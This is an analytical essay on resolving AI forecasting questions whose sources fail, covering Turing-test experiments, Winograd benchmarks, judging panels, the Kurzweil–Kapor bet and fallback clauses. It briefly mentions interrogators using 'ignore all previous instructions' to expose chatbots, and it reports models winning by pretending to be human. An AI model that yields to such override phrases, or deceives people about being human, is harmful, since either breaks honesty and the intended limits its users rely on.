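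For the longer test, 205 people from Prolific played 396 games of 15 minutes each, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5 with the same persona. Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, LLaMa-3.1 56% and ELIZA 17%.

### Would it have won the silver medal?

The experiment shares the main feature of the Loebner finals, a judge who talks to a person and a program at the same time and has to choose between them. Most other details differ.

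| | Loebner finals in the 2010s | Jones and Bergen |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 25 minutes, by most accounts | 5 minutes, then 15 |
| Judges | Four, each meeting every program | 489 students and paid online participants |
| Human opponents | Volunteers who did nothing else | The same participants, switching roles |
| Pass mark | Fool two judges of four (three in one account) | A win rate not significantly below 50% |

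A program with GPT-4.5's 73% chance of fooling any one judge has a 94% chance of fooling at least two out of four, and a 70% chance of fooling at least three. With LLaMa-3.1's 56%, the chance of fooling at least two is 77%. So if the Loebner judges had been like Jones and Bergen's interrogators, GPT-4.5 would very probably have won a silver medal in its first year.

Jones and Bergen's own pass mark is easier to meet with fewer games, because the result is then less likely to differ significantly from 50%. GPT-4.5 without a persona won 42% of its 76 games on Prolific, which was not significantly below chance. The same percentage over 1,000 games would have been a clear failure. A platform that adopted this criterion would also need to fix the number of games, or a developer could pass by running a small test.

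The larger problem is that the Loebner judges were probably harder to fool. In 2011, four judges each tested four programs and identified the computer every time, giving sixteen correct verdicts. If those programs were only as convincing as ELIZA, and the judges as easily fooled as the interrogators in the five-minute test, the chance of sixteen correct verdicts would be 0.77¹⁶, or about 1.5%. With ELIZA's lower success rate from the 15-minute test, it would be about 5%.

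Part of that gap may come from the extra time. Among Prolific participants, LLaMa-3.1's rate fell from 65% in five minutes to 56% in 15, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. The drop for LLaMa-3.1 is small enough that it could be chance. Even if it's real, and another ten minutes lowered the rate by the same amount, the rate would still be about 47%, which gives a better than even chance of fooling at least two judges out of four. The longer conversations alone probably wouldn't have kept these models from winning the medal.

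The choice of judges seems to matter more. LLaMa-3.1 did 19 percentage points worse against undergraduates than against Prolific participants in conversations of the same length. Students asked more logic and mathematics questions, and they could ask a supposed fellow student about campus life. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The most successful interrogators typed something strange or tried a known trick for exposing chatbots, such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. An experienced Loebner judge could have used these tactics in every round.

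Expertise may help less than expected, though. Participants who said they knew a lot about language models, or used chatbots often, were no more accurate than others. Jones and Bergen also caution that the interrogators who used those tricks may just have been better at the game.

### Harder tests

Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, criticise the San Diego experiment on several grounds. Participants had no quiz to check that they understood the task and no reward for a correct verdict. They also switched between asking and answering, and got worse at spotting the program as they played more rounds. Rahimov and colleagues also object to an earlier experiment by Jones and Bergen, in which people chatted with one partner at a time and judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time. They argue that a machine should never do better than 50%, so a higher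 score means the experiment was done incorrectly. The same reasoning would count against GPT-4.5's 73%.

Jones and Bergen suggest that the 73% arose because interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of a person, and some witnesses fit that idea better than others. A charming human would also beat a dull one more than half the time. But the program was still distinguishable from a person. The interrogators noticed a real difference and drew the wrong conclusion from it, and nobody told them after each round whether they had been right. A judge who had learned that the slangy, introverted witness was usually the program could reverse the verdict and be right 73% of the time. GPT-4.5 would then have only about a 30% chance of fooling at least two of four judges, unless someone wrote it a new persona.

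Rahimov and colleagues also compared an easy test with a harder one, using the same small model, Llama 3.2 1B, in both. In the easy test, a participant chatted with one partner for two minutes and then said whether it was a human or an AI. In the harder test, a participant who had passed a quiz chatted with a person and the AI side by side for five minutes, and both humans earned a 50-cent bonus if the participant identified the AI. When the model was instructed to imitate a person, the rate of correct identification was 44% in the easy test and 71% in the harder one. Without those instructions, the rates were 68% and 93%.

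This is good evidence that the format can decide whether a given model passes. It is weaker evidence about which part of the format matters, because the length, layout, quiz and bonus all changed together and each version had only 29 to 41 participants. The model was also tiny by 2025 standards, and a stricter test might hurt a much stronger model less or not at all.

Rahimov and colleagues describe two other experiments in which people nearly always identified the program. In one, which had no time limit, participants identified GPT-4 Turbo 97% of the time. In the other, interrogators had about seven minutes and identified ChatGPT-4 in nine conversations out of ten. Rahimov and colleagues attribute the first result to its longer conversations. The choice of model and instructions could explain as much of it, since GPT-4o without a persona lost 79% of its games in Jones and Bergen's five-minute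 test.

None of these experiments combines 25-minute conversations, expert judges and a current model. Without a test that does, it is likely but not established that a program has met the Loebner standard. An administrator would have to decide whether "likely" is enough for a question that requires a system to pass "reliably". Jones and Bergen suggest future research on experts, rewards and conversations of an hour or more.

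### Three sets of Winograd problems

Winograd problems look easier to replace, because several public collections exist and scoring them takes no judges. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes most of these collections, three of which are plausible substitutes for the contest.

WSC273 consists of 273 sentences from the original collection. The computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote most of that collection in the summer of 2010, at about three schemas an hour. WNLI, part of a larger language benchmark, turns the schemas into true-or-false questions, such as whether the sentence about the councilmen implies that the demonstrators feared violence. Its 145 test items come from schemas that had not been public before. Paid online workers wrote the sentences for WinoGrande, which has about 44,000, each with a blank to fill in.

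| | WSC273 | WNLI | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Experts | Experts | Online workers |
| Test items | 273 | 145 | 1,767 |
| Human score | About 95% | About 95% | 94% |
| Best early result | 90.1% (November 2019) | 89.0% (June 2019) | 79.1% (original paper) |
| Reached 90% | November 2019 | Probably 2019 | About 2021 |

Human scores on the three sets are nearly identical, but machine scores differ enough that an administrator could not treat the sets as interchangeable. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) reports that the researchers who built WinoGrande also achieved the 90.1% on WSC273, using a version of the language model RoBERTa. *WinoWhat* (2025) notes that their best result on WinoGrande was 11 points lower.

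Some of that gap is deliberate. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) explains that the researchers trained groups of simple classifiers on RoBERTa's representations of the sentences, then discarded problems that more than three-quarters of the classifiers got right. The remaining 12,282 problems were unusually hard for that kind of model, though not for people.

A system would therefore have reached a 90% threshold in 2019 on WSC273, and probably on WNLI too, where the best system in June needed only two more correct answers. On WinoGrande, that happened about two years later, when a program called UNICORN scored 91.2%. The choice of test would have mattered even more for the question about the best contest score by May 2020, where the community predicted 88.7%. That forecast was off by less than two points when judged against WSC273, but by almost ten against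 the original WinoGrande result.

The gap is wider if the system must be general. GPT-4, given a few worked examples, scored 87.5% on WinoGrande in 2023, below the threshold. Ethan Mollick's claim that GPT-3 had met the weak AGI question's Winograd condition is therefore hard to defend if "a robust version" of the challenge means WinoGrande.

No existing test is an obvious replacement for the Winograd Schema Challenge. WinoGrande is harder for machines, but Kocijan and colleagues consider many of its items flawed and far from the original rules for a schema. WSC273 follows those rules better, but programs can solve 37 of its sentences from simple word associations, such as the one between "roof" and "repaired", and it has been on the web for years. WNLI's test items are probably the closest match to a contest with new problems, but there are few of them.

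Another 60 schemas that Davis wrote in 2015 for a planned running of the competition may be a better substitute than any of these. They were still unpublished in 2022, and testing a system on them would come close to holding the contest. With only 60 items, the result would be a little noisy, since a system that can solve 85% of such problems has about an 18% chance of scoring 90% or more.

### Objections to a substitute

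An easier replacement test can produce a Yes that the original might not have. If "by 2026" in Question 73 means before the year began, Jones and Bergen's five-minute results came out in time, but their 15-minute results, which appeared in May 2026, were too late. An administrator who considers five minutes long enough would then resolve the question as Yes, while one who insists on at least 15 could resolve it as No.

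A defender of substitution can reply that if the same systems have taken both tests, the administrator can use their scores to compare the tests' difficulty and adjust the pass mark. RoBERTa's results suggest that 90% on WSC273 corresponds to roughly 79% on WinoGrande. ELIZA could provide a similar comparison for Turing tests. If it fools a new panel of judges much more often than the old Loebner programs fooled theirs, the new test is too easy. Comparing scores works less well for WinoGrande than for most datasets, because its filter was aimed at RoBERTa in particular, and the two sets might be closer in difficulty for a different kind of model.

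The more serious objection is that the results of possible replacements are often public by the time a source fails. Anyone comparing the three Winograd datasets today can look up when each reached 90%, and therefore which date each choice would produce. Even a scrupulous administrator may find the reasons for one dataset more persuasive after seeing that it supports the answer they already believed, and forecasters cannot check whether this happened.

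Voiding the question leaves them only one decision to distrust, whereas substitution involves choosing a test, an edition and often a pass mark.

One remedy is to resolve the question only if every reasonable substitute gives the same answer. In 2026, the question of whether any program has reached 90% on Winograd problems resolves Yes on both WSC273 and WinoGrande. In May 2020, the answer was Yes on one dataset and No on the other, so the rule would have failed and the question should have been voided. The rule would also leave question 73 unresolved if administrators consider both the five-minute and the 15-minute tests reasonable.

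The choice between Winograd datasets hardly matters for the weak AGI question, which resolves when a single system first meets all four conditions. No system is known to have met the Atari condition, so the date is the same whether the Winograd condition was first met in 2019 or 2021. The Turing test is more troublesome because the system that passes it must also meet the other conditions. GPT-4.5 has the best result, but OpenAI has retired it, so nobody outside the company can easily find out whether it could also play *Montezuma's Revenge*.

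People also disagree about what the replacement should be equivalent to. The creators of the Winograd challenge wanted to measure common sense, but Kocijan and colleagues, who include several of those creators, concluded that it had failed to do so. Language models learned to resolve the pronouns without reliably acquiring the knowledge that people use for the task. If administrators replaced the test with whatever best served its original purpose, the 90% scores of 2019 would not count. Administrators would also have to find a good test of common sense, and the challenge's creators doubt that any set of short, simple problems can provide one.

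Bergen's view that the Turing test increasingly measures humanlikeness raises the same difficulty. An administrator who thinks "silver" was meant to indicate intelligence might reject GPT-4.5's win because the model used slang and pretended not to know things. But the Loebner judges would have accepted those tactics, and people who forecast on a Turing test knew that it rewards imitation. A replacement is fairer if it matches what the old test required a system to do rather than what its inventors hoped to prove, because forecasters could read the rules, while the purpose was open to argument from the start.

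## Letting named people decide, or scoring without an outcome

An administrator who replaces a lost test makes a judgement that forecasters could not consider when they made their predictions. A question's author can instead name the person who will make that judgement at the start. The main argument for this is that people are easier to replace than tests. When the Loebner Prize ended, nobody could simply set up a new contest of the same difficulty, but if a judge dies, a successor can read the same question and examine the evidence available by then. A judge can also use evidence that the author never imagined, such as Jones and Bergen's experiment.

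### Councils and panels

Metaculus uses Resolution Councils for questions it thinks could be in the site's top 1% for impact. A council is a person or group, named in the resolution criteria, who decides how the question resolves. If a member is unavailable, Metaculus may choose a replacement.

Council members still have to find the resolution that best fits the question and its criteria. They could have decided whether a new Turing test was close enough to the "silver" one in question 73, but they could not have given a date for the Loebner Prize's first silver medal, because none was awarded.

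Disputes over the weak AGI question go to a panel of its author and two AI experts he chooses in good faith, who decide by majority vote. The general AI question resolves on whichever comes first: a demonstration, a credible statement by the system's developers, or a decision by a similar panel. The panel could therefore rule that a system qualifies before anyone has watched it assemble the model car.

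This kind of panel gives the author a lot of influence. He loses the vote only if both experts he picked vote against him. If each disagrees with him 20% of the time, independently, he loses in 4% of cases.

*AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), a long list that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned, uses "resolution council" as a placeholder in many of its questions. One is about how much the Chinese government will spend on training AI models between 2024 and 2040. The government probably won't publish the figure, so the question would resolve to the council's best guess.

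The list also marks some questions as possibly unresolvable, or too difficult to resolve, and suggests paying a group such as Samotsvety to forecast on them anyway. Its compilers admit that the boundary between these and ordinary tournament questions is fairly arbitrary. One question asks how much extinction risk a training run much larger than GPT-4's would pose. They doubt that even a council would help there, since its members might know no more than the forecasters. A judge can't settle what the probability of a catastrophe was in the way they could settle whether a chatbot passed a test last year.

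Judges can sometimes rule on a test that nobody ran. The Manifold market *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* has a fallback if no AI beats the community in time and no negative result appears in the last quarter of 2025. It then resolves to the creator's credence that an existing AI could have done it, given four months of one engineer's time. Traders had the market at 51%, and one complained that it was "pretty much a coinflip". The same approach would suit the *Montezuma's Revenge* part of the weak AGI question.

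### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029. According to Kapor and Kurzweil's *Bet 1*, the $20,000 stakes go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins or the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. The Long Now Foundation, a non-profit that promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet through its Long Bets website.

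The rules in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) put a committee of three in charge. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat or name someone to fill it, and those two members choose a third. If either man is unavailable and has named nobody, the foundation appoints a person who best represents the views in his published essay about the bet. If the two sides can't agree on a third member, the foundation picks someone with a "middle ground" position.

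The committee then chooses three judges and three human participants whom the judges do not know. In each trial, every judge spends two hours exchanging text messages with each of the three humans and with the computer, for a total of 24 hours of interviews. A full session has at least three trials.

To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must also be at least as high as that of two of the humans.

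Suppose a program imitates people perfectly, so that each judge ranks the candidates at random and calls only the lowest-ranked one a machine. It will pass a given trial 9 times out of 16, or about 56% of the time. (Without ties between the medians the figure would be exactly 50%, but ties count in the computer's favour.)

The rules leave the committee to decide how to combine the results of several trials. If the program needs to pass only one of three, its chance of success is 92%. If it needs two, the chance is 59%, and if it needs all three, 18%. The committee's decision could matter more than any improvement in the program.

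The committee will also have to interpret the word "human". The rules exclude anyone whose intelligence has been enhanced through machine intelligence, including by using an external computer. Read literally, that could disqualify nearly everybody in 2029. The sensible reading is probably that judges and participants can't use such help during the test, and the committee can adopt that reading.

### What happens if nobody stages the test

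Anyone who calls for a session before 2029 has to find the money for it, and the Long Now Foundation can refuse to hold more than two such sessions if they become too burdensome. Neither condition applies to the final session in 2029, so the foundation seems to be expected to hold it, though the rules contain no separate promise that it will and no penalty if it doesn't.

If the foundation doesn't hold the test, Kapor wins on a literal reading, because he wins unless a computer has passed by the end of 2029. This would be like resolving the question about the cancelled Winograd contest as No, since the result would have nothing to do with computers.

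Unlike the Loebner questions, the bet has ways of avoiding that result. If the rules prove infeasible, Kurzweil and Kapor can agree to change them, or the committee can change them if either man is unavailable. They could accept a test run by a university, for example. Under the Long Now Foundation's *The Rules of Long Bets*, a bet is also over if both bettors are alive and agree on who won. Otherwise the foundation decides the outcome.

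The main remaining weakness is that the foundation itself may not survive. It takes half the growth of the fund that holds the stakes, and *The Million Dollar Long Bet* explains that part of the growth pays for adjudicating future bets. This is a better arrangement than searching for sponsors, as the Loebner Prize did, although a $20,000 bet produces little income. *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* calls the site dysfunctional as a prediction market. In *On a long bet*, someone who had bet that a Long Bets web address would survive far into the future concluded that he had really been betting on how long the organisation would last. Still, the bet with Kapor was intended to be the site's first, and the foundation would have an obvious reputational reason to see it through.

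Forecasters who follow the bet face different risks on Manifold and Metaculus. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* resolves YES only if the foundation announces that Kurzweil won, and its creator clarified that no other Turing test counts. Barnett's Metaculus question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), is about whether an AI completes the test in the bet. If Kapor conceded without a test and the foundation announced Kurzweil's victory, the Manifold market would resolve YES, while the Metaculus question could reasonably resolve No. If the foundation closed without an announcement, the Manifold market would have no written rule for how to resolve.

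An October 2025 copy of the Metaculus question shows 525 forecasters at 85%, and an undated copy of the Manifold market shows 60%. Some of that gap may come from the wording, the dates of the copies, or the different groups of people.

Traders on another market, *AGI When?*, have discussed a concession. One thought Kurzweil should lose under a strict reading of the rules, because nobody would train an AI to lie well enough to pass. GPT-4.5's results with a persona make that reason less convincing, though keeping up a pretence with a suspicious judge is much harder for two hours than for five minutes.

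### Ajeya Cotra's judgement of her own forecasts

In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra published ten forecasts of what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. In each of five areas she chose an easier task she thought about 80% likely and a harder one she thought about 20% likely. She scored them five months early, on 13 August, on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026).

| Task | Forecast | Verdict in August |
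|---|---|---|
| Play *Pokémon* or a similar game as well as a ten-year-old | 80% | Met |
| Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at *Slay the Spire 2* | 20% | Not met |
| Organise a child's birthday party | 80% | Unclear |
| Organise a wedding with 100 guests | 20% | Not met |
| Make a coherent four-minute video | 80% | Not yet, but close |
| Make a short film of festival standard | 20% | Not yet |
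| Make a simple visual novel | 80% | Probably met |
| Make a text adventure or visual novel to match admired examples | 20% | Not met |
| Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | 80% | Met |
| Write a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue | 20% | Ambiguous |

She had revisited the list because of its forecast about a mathematics paper. AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and she assumed this settled the forecast. When she posted about it, several people replied that AI agents couldn't explain their work well enough to write the paper themselves. The forecast required a paper written "from scratch". She concluded that it was ambiguous but had been "beaten in spirit", because she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics.

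Cotra delegated much of the checking to two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol. Fable's answer on the birthday party was that an AI had probably organised one somewhere without anybody documenting it, while Sol's was that it probably hadn't happened. Cotra leaned towards Sol's answer but left the verdict as unclear, since an AI might manage it if someone put more into the set-up than a children's party would justify.

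The two unclear verdicts have a large effect on her record. If the other eight stay as they were in August, with the visual novel counted as met, her average Brier score is 0.10 when the party counts and the paper doesn't. When the paper counts and the party doesn't, which is how she leans, her score is 0.22, not much better than the 0.25 she would have got by answering 50% every time.

Cotra is willing to rule against her own forecasts, which is encouraging, but a forecaster can care about more than a Brier score. She has argued that AI may progress very quickly, and counting the paper milestone as met supports that view. Her tentative verdict on the party milestone doesn't, so the two verdicts together show no obvious bias. They also show that even the person who wrote a forecast may not know what it covers until someone else objects.

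### Judges who are missing, biased or divided

A named judge may be dead or uninterested by the time a question has to be resolved. This is a serious problem for a question whose range extends to 2200, and the weak AGI question's panel depends on an author who would have to choose the other members. Kurzweil and Kapor will both be around 80 in 2029, but their rules provide for substitutes. Metaculus can also replace council members as long as it survives, and if it closes, nobody will receive a score anyway.

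Bias is harder to deal with because the people who know most about AI often work for the companies whose systems they would judge. One trader refused to bet on Manifold's weak AGI market for this reason. A judge can at least promise not to forecast, as the creator of the market on out-forecasting Metaculus did. Kurzweil's behaviour is also mildly reassuring. When people claimed in 2014 that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed a Turing test, he stood to win a bet by agreeing. *How hard should the Turing test be?* reports that he found the program lacking and posted a transcript.

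A panel can openly include biased members and try to balance them, as the Kurzweil–Kapor committee does. But if each side's member always supports that side, the third member decides the verdict, and the panel is only as accurate as that person. Three neutral members who are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, would reach the right majority verdict about 90% of the time. Neutral experts who read the same papers probably make some of the same mistakes, so the real advantage would be smaller.

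Those three neutral experts would all agree in only 52% of cases, so some dissent is normal and doesn't mean a panel's decisions are worthless.

There is little evidence about how often people agree on AI milestones. OpenAI compared two reviews of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro. One found 200 broken tasks and the other found 249, so they must have disagreed about at least 49 tasks (7%), and possibly many more. These were narrow technical judgements about whether a test was sound. People would presumably disagree more often about whether a system is "generally intelligent".

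The more basic complaint is that forecasters end up predicting the judge. Suppose a forecaster thinks a system has a 90% chance of meeting the criteria. She expects the judge to accept a system that meets them 80% of the time, and to accept one that doesn't 10% of the time. Her best forecast is:

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 73%

A reader who sees a forecast of 73% can't tell whether the forecaster doubts the system or the judge. If the judge made either mistake only 5% of the time, her forecast would be 86%, close to her real view.

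Some of this happens with every question, since Metaculus's administrators also have to interpret the criteria. The difference becomes small if the judge is predictable, and judges can make themselves more predictable by explaining in advance what would change their minds. *Situational Awareness: a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades an influential 2024 essay's predictions about AI, lists the evidence that would reverse each verdict. If a council published similar rulings on imaginary cases, such as a system that passes a 15-minute Turing test but not a two-hour one, forecasters would have much less to guess.

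### Scoring forecasters against each other

Karger, Monrad, Mellers and Tetlock (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose a way to score forecasts without an outcome or a judge. Two groups of skilled forecasters work on the same question without communicating, and each person is rewarded for predicting the other group's median. If a forecaster reports *r* and the other group's median turns out to be *m*, a simple version of the score is:

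score = −(*r* − *m*)²

The forecaster's best report is her expectation of *m*. If she knows only that the other group is skilled and has access to the same evidence, her best guess about their answer is the answer she would reach by researching the question carefully. She therefore has a reason to do the research, even if the question will never resolve.

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers they could check. Forecasters rewarded by this method were about as accurate as those rewarded in the usual way for being right. The researchers also used the method to estimate how different policies would affect deaths from COVID-19, but those estimates can't be checked directly because a country can't both follow a policy and not follow it. The evidence that reciprocal scoring produces accurate forecasts therefore comes from the checkable questions, which may be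 easier than questions about AI decades from now.

Reciprocal scoring works badly for a forecaster who knows something the other group doesn't. If she believes an event is 80% likely but expects the other group to say 50%, she gets the best score by reporting 50%. The method is therefore not a proper scoring rule for her own belief, and it discourages the unusual opinion that might have improved the forecast.

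In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey on LiveCodeBench Pro, the median expert's forecast was far below the score a model soon achieved. If the institute had scored people on how well they predicted that median, someone who foresaw the high score would have done worse than someone who repeated the experts' mistake.

The result also depends on which group is chosen. In the institute's 2022 tournament, a forecaster who gave the experts' median date for advanced AI would have scored perfectly against the experts but been 14 years off against the superforecasters.

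Reciprocal scoring also can't fix an unclear question. Two groups that interpret "silver" differently will have different medians for reasons unrelated to AI. And Metaculus couldn't fairly apply the method to the weak AGI question now, because its forecasters have been predicting when a system will meet the criteria, not what another group believes.

Reciprocal scoring would be more useful on a new long-range question, where forecasters could give both their own probability and their prediction of the other group's median. The platform could score the prediction of the median within weeks and keep the probability until there is an outcome. A forecaster who disagreed with everyone else could then say so without losing points on the reciprocal score.

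## Writing fallback clauses in advance

A fallback clause sets out in the question's wording what happens if its resolution source fails. Voiding a question or substituting a test, by contrast, happens after the original test has failed, when anyone can see which forecasters would gain. Metaculus considers it best practice for question authors to cover broken assumptions in the wording, but concedes that many don't because such failures are hard to anticipate.

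The Winograd contest suggests that fallback clauses could have prevented some of the damage. The question about the cancelled 2018 contest was replaced by one that depended on another contest in the same series. A one-sentence fallback clause could have resolved the replacement to the best published accuracy on the WSC273 schemas if no contest took place, and its forecasters would have received a score.

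That choice would also have been easier to trust in 2018 than in 2020, because in 2018 nobody knew how quickly language models would get better at solving those schemas.

### The parts of a clause

A fallback clause starts with a trigger, the event that brings it into effect. "If the contest ends" is a weak trigger because struggling organisers often don't announce that they have given up. A deadline, such as two years without a final, is more reliable. A benchmark question also needs a trigger for corrections, since a publisher can replace the problems without closing the benchmark.

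Someone then has to declare that the trigger has occurred and post a dated notice. Without that notice, some forecasters will use the old test and others its replacement.

A fallback clause should list replacement tests in order, so that the administrator takes the first one that exists instead of choosing among them. Each replacement needs its own pass mark, because a score of 90% can be much harder to reach on one dataset than on another. The clause should also identify which version of the original test counts and link to an archived copy of its rules. If a benchmark's answers are secret, the question still depends on the publisher to run the test, even when the rules are archived.

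A waiting period separates a temporary interruption from a permanent one. If it is too short, a website outage can move the question to another source, and if it is too long, forecasters spend years predicting a contest that no longer exists.

Finally, the clause needs a default for when every replacement fails. There are four common choices:

- "No" suits a question about what an organisation will do, but it makes the forecast partly about the organisation's survival.
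- Voiding suits a question whose answer nobody can establish.
- The last published value suits a figure that changes slowly. It is a poor choice for AI scores. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose by 57 percentage points in eight months, so at that pace a value three months old would be about 21 points too low.
- A named judge can deal with circumstances that the author did not foresee, at the cost of making the outcome depend on that person's judgement.

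### What existing clauses leave open

Metaculus suggests two sentences for question writers who don't want administrators to substitute another source. The first is "If [this source] is no longer available, the question will resolve Ambiguously." This wouldn't clearly have covered the Loebner Prize, which held its last contest in 2019. Its web archive was still online in August 2026, so the source was in one sense still available. The second is "This question tracks publications by [this source], regardless of publications by other sources." This rules out a substitute, but the question writer would still need to specify what happens if the source stops publishing.

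Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* is about the Turing test in the bet between Kurzweil and Kapor. The winning model must pass "according to Longbets, or an equivalent test if Longbets no longer exists". A more likely problem is that Long Bets survives but the bet ends in 2029 without any model passing. The fallback would not apply then, and there would be no model to name. The market's creator also did not define an equivalent test. If the result is ambiguous, the market "may resolve to mod consensus or N/A", which could mean a payout or a refund.

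Markets on the best AI model often use Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users vote between answers from unnamed models. Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* stays open if the leaderboard is unavailable and resolves on the first check after it returns. If the leaderboard never returns, the market "will resolve based on another resolution source".

Polymarket names no replacement leaderboard, and another one might rank a different company first. If the original leaderboard were offline just from 31 December to 10 January, a model released on 5 January could settle a market about the end of 2026. The rules are much more precise about ties, which Polymarket can break by alphabetical order of company name.

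Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* lists a market that uses the same leaderboard but resolves to No if the leaderboard becomes permanently unavailable. If the website closed, the first market would therefore switch to another source, while this one would resolve to No. Neither market's rules set a date on which an outage becomes permanent, so holders of No shares in the second market would have a reason to argue for an early date.

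The second market does specify that it uses the leaderboard's scores with "style control" turned off, a detail that question writers often miss. Style control adjusts scores for features such as an answer's length and formatting, so the same model can have two official scores on the same day.

Kalshi handles most source failures in its rulebook instead of in each contract. Under its *Position Accountability and Other Rulebook Changes* (2024), Kalshi can replace a source after trading has begun if it becomes unavailable or changes significantly. The new source must be "objective and verifiable", and Kalshi must announce it. If Kalshi sends the outcome to its review committee, the committee has 24 hours to decide.

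The powers in Kalshi's rulebook cover almost any failure of a leaderboard, but they have the same weakness as substitution by an administrator, because traders learn what the replacement is only when Kalshi chooses it. Kalshi's individual contracts can be more specific. For example, one contract on the Chatbot Arena rankings says that if a company renames a model, the contract still applies to the model under its new name.

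### LIBOR

Banks and investors have used fallback clauses with far more money at stake. LIBOR was a set of interest rates based on what large banks in London estimated they would pay to borrow. Loans, bonds and derivatives worth hundreds of trillions of dollars depended on it. Many older contracts provided only for a brief interruption. They called for asking several banks for quotes and, if that failed, using the last published rate. After a permanent closure, reusing that rate would have turned many floating-rate bonds into fixed-rate ones.

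In 2020 the International Swaps and Derivatives Association, a trade body, published standard fallback terms that firms could add to existing derivatives. The terms were triggered by either an official announcement that LIBOR had ended or would end, or a regulator's announcement that the rate no longer represented the market it was supposed to measure.

For dollar contracts, the replacement was based on SOFR, the cost of overnight loans backed by US government debt. SOFR was usually lower than LIBOR, so the terms added the median difference between the two rates over the previous five years, which was about 0.26 percentage points for three-month loans. The Financial Conduct Authority, the British regulator, made the triggering announcement on 5 March 2021, and the main dollar LIBOR rates ended on 30 June 2023.

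The second kind of trigger would suit a benchmark that still exists but has become too easy or turned out to be full of errors. The adjustment is also worth copying. For example, a question about FrontierMath, which now has two versions, could convert its threshold using the median score difference among models tested on both.

The end of LIBOR suggests that many authors may not write such clauses without outside pressure. Even with so much money at stake, many contracts had no workable fallback, and Congress passed a law in 2022 to provide one.

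### The missing inflation figure

Users of the US consumer price index had a few weeks' notice, compared with more than two years for LIBOR's users. During a government shutdown, officials collected no price data between 1 October and 12 November 2025 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *2025 Federal Government Shutdown Impact on Consumer Expenditure Surveys*). On 21 November the bureau cancelled its October report (Bloomberg Law, *BLS Axes October CPI Report, Sets Dec. 18 for November Data*, 2025). It could still obtain October values for a few of the index's components, so the source had failed only in part.

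The US Treasury needed an October figure because it adjusts payments on some of its bonds for inflation. Those bonds had a fallback clause, but Bloomberg Law's *Traders in $7 Trillion Market Turn to Obscure Option to CPI Data* (2025) described such mechanisms as decades old and untested. The clause assumes that prices keep rising at their average monthly pace over the previous year. The index had been 315.301 in September 2024 and 324.800 in September 2025, so the October value was:

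324.800 × (324.800 / 315.301)^(1/12) ≈ 325.604

*Treasury Uses Index Contingency Provisions for Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities* (U.S. Treasury, 2025) announced exactly that number on 26 November. The Treasury would not replace it for these payments even if the bureau later published a real one. Forecasting questions need a similar rule making the fallback result final, because a contest or leaderboard can come back after the fallback has taken effect.

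Polymarket's rules for its market on annual inflation in October relied on the bureau's October report and had no fallback. The last recorded trades still put the 3.0% option at 99.9 cents. In a companion market on monthly inflation, the 0.3% option reached 100 cents, according to Orrery's *The market moved*. September's official figures were 3.0% and 0.3%, so Polymarket apparently settled both markets on the previous month's data. That is a reasonable way to fill the gap, but traders could not have learned it from the rules.

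Other methods would have given a different annual rate. One version of Kalshi's inflation contract has a formula for missing data, though it may not have been in force that autumn. The formula divides the latest index by its value a year earlier, raises the result to the power of 13/12, and subtracts 1.

| Method | Annual inflation for October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Repeat September's rate | 3.0% |
| Compare the Treasury's estimated index with October 2024 | 3.1% |
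| Apply Kalshi's formula | 3.3% |

The three methods use nearly the same data, yet a contract on whether inflation exceeded 3.2% would have resolved to Yes under only one of them. Kalshi's exponent looks like a mistake, because it puts 13 months of price rises into a 12-month rate. Nobody would notice such an error while the official figures kept appearing, but an author can catch it by testing the clause on a month whose official figure is known.

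Kalshi warned regulators in its *CFTC Regulation 40.6 Amendment Regarding Contracts whose Source Agencies may be affected* (2023) that a long government shutdown could delay inflation data. A clause in Robinhood's *CPI in October*, a contract about October 2026, extends the deadline to the data's release or six months after the shutdown ends, whichever comes first.

This clause works well for late data, but the October 2025 data were never published. Under the same terms, traders could have waited until May 2026 for a report that the bureau had cancelled in November 2025, and the clause provides no value to use if the extension ends without data. A better clause would end the waiting period as soon as the source announces that it will not publish. Kalshi's unemployment contract does at least provide a value, since it uses the last available month's data if there is none on the expiration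 date.

### A redrafted Loebner question

The original question about the Loebner silver medal ended as Ambiguous after a month. Suppose an author had instead written the following version in late 2018, after the last finals in the traditional format:

*When will a program win the Loebner Prize's silver medal, or pass an equivalent test if the contest ends?*

1. The question resolves to the date on which the Loebner Prize awards a silver medal in the 2018 format.
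2. In the 2018 format, at least four judges each exchange text with one program and one human at the same time, for at least 20 minutes, and then choose which is human. An archived copy of the 2018 rules accompanies this question.
3. The fallback starts when the organisers formally announce the end of the contest or of this format, or after 24 months without a final in this format, whichever comes first. A Metaculus administrator will post a dated notice. The original contest will not regain its special status if it returns.
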